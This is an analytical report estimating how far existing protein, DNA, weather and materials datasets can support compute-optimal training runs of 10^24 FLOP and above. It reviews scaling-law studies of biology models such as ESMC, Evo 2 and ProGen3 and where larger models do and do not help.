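With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. Compute-optimal training is the mix that gives the lowest prediction error. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models and found that model size and the number of tokens should grow in equal proportion. Their results imply about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes training compute depend only on the amount of data:

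6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

Twice as much data therefore supports four times as much compute.

Epoch AI arrived at its figure of about 7 billion known protein sequences by adding up the parts of the main databases that don't overlap. Biohub's 2026 atlas, which draws on eight public databases, has a similar total of 6.8 billion, according to Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*. At an average of 250 amino acids each, 7 billion sequences contain about 1.8 trillion tokens:

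0.3 × (1.8 × 10^12)² ≈ 10^24 FLOP

The model would have 90 billion parameters, and its training run would be almost exactly the size of ESM3's, although ESM3 reached 1.8 trillion tokens by repeating a smaller dataset. The average sequence length is uncertain because many sequences are fragments from DNA in soil or seawater samples. If the average were 300 amino acids, training would take 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

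DNA data can support larger training runs. OpenGenome2, the dataset that Brixi and colleagues compiled for Evo 2, contains 8.8 trillion letters, enough to train a model with 440 billion parameters using 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The public archives hold more, since OpenGenome2 is a curated selection. The table shows what a compute-optimal run at each threshold would need.

| Training run (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Compared with all known proteins | Compared with OpenGenome2 |
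|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | Equal | 0.2 times |
| 10^25 | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 3.2 times | 0.7 times |
| 10^26 | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 10 times | 2.1 times |
| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 32 times | 6.6 times |

Between 2022 and 2023, the number of sequences grew by 31% in the DNA archive GenBank and by 20% in the protein database MGnify. At 20% growth a year, there would be enough protein data for a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about six years. If the DNA dataset OpenGenome2 grew by 31% a year, it would be large enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in under three years and 10^27 FLOP in about seven. However, these growth rates include near-copies of known sequences, so the supply of useful data probably grows more slowly.

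### The right ratio for proteins

Twenty tokens per parameter may not be the best ratio for biology. In *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained more than 300 protein models and used about 260 of them to find the best ratio, with budgets from 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP. They found that it depends on the training method. With ten times as much compute, a model that predicts the next amino acid should be four times as large and train on three times as much data, while a model that fills in hidden amino acids should be six times as large and train on only 1.7 times as much data.

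The table extends both formulas to 1.8 trillion tokens and adds the ratio that Biohub used for its protein model ESMC-6B.

| Basis for the ratio | Parameters | Compute for one pass through known proteins (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 billion | 10^24 |
| Cheng and colleagues, next amino acid | 105 billion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Cheng and colleagues, hidden amino acids | 7 trillion | 7 × 10^25 |
| ESMC-6B | 1.7 billion | 2 × 10^22 |

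The estimate of 7 × 10^25 FLOP is too uncertain to use as a forecast. It is about 70,000 times the largest compute budget that Cheng and colleagues tested, so a small error in the formula produces a huge error in the estimate. In the formula, the optimal amount of data grows with compute to the power of 0.23. If the true exponent were 0.30 and the formula were accurate at the middle of the tested range, the same data would support only about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

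Biohub chose a very different balance of model size and data. ESMC-6B also learned by filling in hidden amino acids, but it has 6 billion parameters and processed 6.2 trillion tokens, or about 1,000 tokens per parameter. For the same compute, Cheng and colleagues' formula recommends roughly 85 billion parameters and 480 billion tokens. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* describes only the two smaller ESMC models as trained past the compute-optimal point, so the developers presumably thought the largest was close to it. Cheng and colleagues optimised for the fewest errors in guessing amino acids, while Biohub optimised for how much the model learned about protein structure.

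With estimates this far apart, 10^24 FLOP is only a reasonable middle value. The DNA estimate is also uncertain. Evo 2 was trained on about 230 DNA letters per parameter, and at that ratio one pass through OpenGenome2 would take only 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024), in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, found almost no benefit from scale. Their models, with up to 650 million parameters, all levelled off at the same error. A 35-million-parameter model they trained for an hour on one H100 reached a perplexity of 11.43, against 10.98 for ESM2-15B. Perplexity is roughly the number of amino acids that remain plausible to the model at each position. But they took the larger model's score from another paper, and their formula produces some implausible model sizes. For 10^17 FLOP, it gives about 50 billion parameters, which would leave enough compute to train on only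 about a thousand proteins.

### Repeats and near-copies

A developer who runs out of new data can repeat the old. Ten passes through all known proteins with the 90-billion-parameter model would take 10^25 FLOP. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), a survey of work on text, supports this approach up to a point. It finds that when the supply of data is fixed, training a smaller model for longer can be as worthwhile as enlarging it.

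Whether repeating data works for protein models depends on how varied the data are. When Cheng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 13 passes through a standard database of 54 million sequences, it overfitted if its task was to fill in hidden amino acids. They fixed this by adding sequences from environmental samples, which brought the total to 939 million.

Many of the 7 billion known proteins are also closely related. Biohub grouped ESMC's training sequences by similarity, using a cut-off of 70% identical amino acids, and got about 2.5 billion groups. Taking one protein of 250 amino acids from each group would give 0.6 trillion tokens, enough for only about 10^23 FLOP at the text ratio.

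Adding new sequences doesn't always improve performance either. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) compared 14 models trained on yearly versions of the same protein database, from 2011 to 2024. Between 2018 and 2021 the database gained a billion sequences, but the models got worse at predicting the effects of mutations. The models were small, and there was only one for each year, so some of the variation may be due to chance. The researchers saw no sign that the models had learned all they could from sequences, and they point out that Earth may have up to 10^12 species of microbes, most of them unsequenced.

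### Where larger models do better

The best evidence for scaling comes from Biohub's ESMC models. Biohub used each model's internal representations to predict which amino acids touch in the folded protein. Accuracy rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute, up to the 6-billion-parameter model. The older ESM2 models improved little between 3 and 15 billion parameters. In *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a set of slides on the Biohub research, Yoo attributes this to ESM2's small dataset of about 50 million sequences, compared with 56 times as many for ESMC.

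Each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain. Biohub calls this "non-diminishing returns", although each improvement takes ten times as much compute as the last. A run of 10^25 FLOP would use 42 times ESMC-6B's compute and, if the trend continued, would yield about 1.6 more improvements of the same size.

ESMFold2 also predicts structures more accurately when the ESMC model inside it has had more training compute. On one benchmark, it correctly predicted how antibodies attach to their targets in 50% of cases from a single sequence, while AlphaFold 3 did so in 47% using related sequences. Both figures have a margin of about two points, so the models are effectively tied, but matching AlphaFold 3 without related sequences is still an advance. ESMFold2 is only partly independent of such sequences because, according to Latent Space, its developers also trained it on structures predicted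 by AlphaFold 2.

Profluent's ProGen3 models range from 112 million to 46 billion parameters. *Biology has scaling laws too*, an investor's account of the work published by Air Street Press, reports that the larger models made fewer prediction errors, generated proteins from a wider range of families, and improved more with further training on laboratory results. The last finding suggests that experimental data could make large models more worthwhile, though lower prediction error doesn't guarantee better results on every task.

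The 40-billion-parameter DNA model Evo 2 predicts sequences better than its smaller version and is more sensitive to deletions in two kinds of small RNA. But the larger model was also trained on almost four times as much data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. *AI for Biologists* describes another test, in which researchers asked a general language model to judge from DNA whether a mutation causes disease. Its accuracy was 49% alone, 61% with an older DNA model attached and 80% with Evo 2. This shows that a better DNA model can make a large difference, though the two differ in design as well as scale.

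### Where larger models do no better

Scaling seems to stop improving performance on ProteinGym, a collection of more than 200 laboratory datasets on mutations. The blogger arogozhnikov (2026) summarises an analysis by the researcher Pascal Notin, who found that in several families of protein model, performance levels off above 1 billion parameters and falls above 5 billion. Simple methods that combine related sequences with protein structure beat models with billions of parameters, and Evo 2 ranks near the bottom.

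Evo 2 ranks low partly because of its safety measures. Its training data exclude viruses that infect humans, but the benchmark includes proteins from those viruses. Brixi and colleagues found no correlation between the model's predictions and measurements for such proteins. On bacterial and human proteins, they found it competitive with the best protein models that also predict one token at a time.

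Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, suggest that the decline occurs because model size, the choice of training data and chance can all bias the probabilities that researchers use to judge mutations. *Protein Language Models*, the paper that introduced the AMPLIFY models, questions the underlying assumption that sequence databases accurately reflect which proteins work well. Scientists have sequenced some groups of organisms far more than others, for example, so a larger model could become better at reproducing the database without becoming better at judging mutations.

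Some small models predict the effects of mutations very well. Valence Labs' *Tackling protein language model training* describes a Genentech model that trained for one day and predicted these effects about as well as a 3-billion-parameter ESM model that had used over 15,000 times as many chip-hours. Tencent's HyPLM-Flash similarly matched ESMC-6B with about 1/83 of the compute. But Serrano and colleagues list the Genentech model's perplexity as 13.72, clearly worse than the larger models' scores. It had learned less about protein sequences in general, and the mutation tests didn't show the difference.

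Newer results on model size are mixed. *ProtLingo* (2026) found that larger conventional models generally still scored highest on mutation and related tasks. The ProtLingo model was the most efficient, but the paper measured efficiency as score divided by the number of active parameters, which strongly favours small models.

Adding laboratory measurements improves predictions more reliably than making models larger. The best of the 14 models that Spinner and colleagues tested had an average correlation of 0.38 with experiments. When the researchers also trained a simple predictor on 10% of the measurements for each protein, the correlation rose to 0.52, and with 80% it rose to about 0.675. Some of this gain may have come from seeing other mutations at the same positions, but more measurements also helped when the researchers trained and tested the predictor on separate parts of each protein.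 They also used four experiments that measured nearly the same mutations in one bacterial enzyme. After training on the first experiment, the predictor had a correlation of around 0.6 with the later ones. Models without laboratory data matched this only once they had sequence databases from about 2020.

Results like these fit Epoch AI's conclusion in its 2026 survey that the availability and quality of data limit biology models more than compute does. This is an informed judgement, because the survey counted models and didn't test their performance. *AI for Biologists* also attributes models' improvement on unfamiliar proteins and species more to richer inputs than to extra parameters. For example, the protein model SaProt takes a description of the local structure as input alongside each amino acid.

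ESMC's developers could gain so much from more compute only after making the dataset 56 times larger, so their results need not contradict Epoch AI. Both cases suggest that more compute helps much more when varied new data come with it.

### Weather and materials

Forecasters are unlikely to use 10^25 FLOP to train a model on historical weather alone. GraphCast was trained on 39 years of records, and each new year adds less than 3%. Climate simulations could supply far more data. However, Astra recently matched GenCast with about a tenth of the training compute, which suggests that better methods currently help more than larger training runs.

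Chemists can produce new data whenever they have the computing time, but Meta's team gained little from a version of its materials model UMA with eight times as many parameters. To use 10^25 FLOP with model size and data growing equally, the team would need to train a model with about 15 billion parameters on about 10 billion simulated structures. That model would run about 22 times slower than UMA-L. A million-step simulation of 1,000 atoms would take five months instead of a week, so few chemists would want to use the model.

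### What could increase demand for compute

Predicted structures are the most immediate source of new training data. Biohub has published 1.1 billion of them. At AlphaFold 2's training cost of about 7 × 10^11 FLOP per amino acid, one pass through structures averaging 300 amino acids would take

(1.1 × 10^9) × 300 × (7 × 10^11) ≈ 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP

That is around 75 times AlphaFold 2's training compute, and five passes would exceed 10^24 FLOP. But most of these structures have no experimental results to check them against, so their errors would be hard to remove.

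Data for models of whole cells falls further short. The public CELLxGENE database contains measurements of over 150 million cells. If a model were trained on 2,000 genes from each cell, it would have 300 billion tokens, enough for about 3 × 10^22 FLOP at the text ratio. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need nearly 3 billion cells. Large new programmes to collect biological data could close some of this gap, especially if developers also trained the model on images, proteins and DNA. But combining data types adds less information than the token counts suggest, because most known protein sequences are translations of known DNA.

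Reinforcement learning could use almost unlimited compute, as AlphaProof did in mathematics, but only if something can check the results quickly. A computer checked AlphaProof's proofs, but checking a biological design usually requires a laboratory experiment. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an update published a year after the model's release, reports that researchers tested 285 AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria and found 16 that worked. The institute plans to extend this cycle of design and testing to whole genomes. Experiments will limit this kind of training long before compute does, unless laboratories become able to test designs by the million or developers let another model judge them.

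### What could reduce it

Better network designs let developers do more with the same compute. Evo 2's design runs up to 1.3 times faster than a standard transformer on sequences of 16,000 letters and three times faster on a million. These speedups are too small to offset a tenfold increase in training compute, but changing the balance between model size and data can also help. Cheng and colleagues matched the training compute of two existing protein models, ProGen2-xlarge and the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, and their models did better on a range of tasks.

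A smaller model doesn't always take less compute to train. The 300-million-parameter ESMC performs about as well as the 650-million-parameter ESM2, but it took 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP to train, about three times the formula's estimate for the older model. Biohub's *ESMC* describes the smaller versions as overtrained for use on local machines. The developers used more compute in training so that users would need less to run the model, which makes sense for popular tools but doesn't help developers stay under a cap on training compute.

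Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, also requires someone to train the large model first. Researchers distilled Evo 2 into Evo2HiC, a model of how DNA folds inside the cell, and cut the time and memory needed for later uses by a factor of 500. Distillation reduces the number of large training runs that science needs because more laboratories can benefit from each one.

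Developers can also use more compute when they run a model. When ESMFold2 generated 1,000 possible structures for each antibody and its target and picked the most promising, its success rate rose from 49% to 65%. A faster version with half as many layers also reached 65% with 1,000 attempts, so for this task extra attempts made up for the smaller network. The compute used for those attempts would not count towards a cap on training compute.
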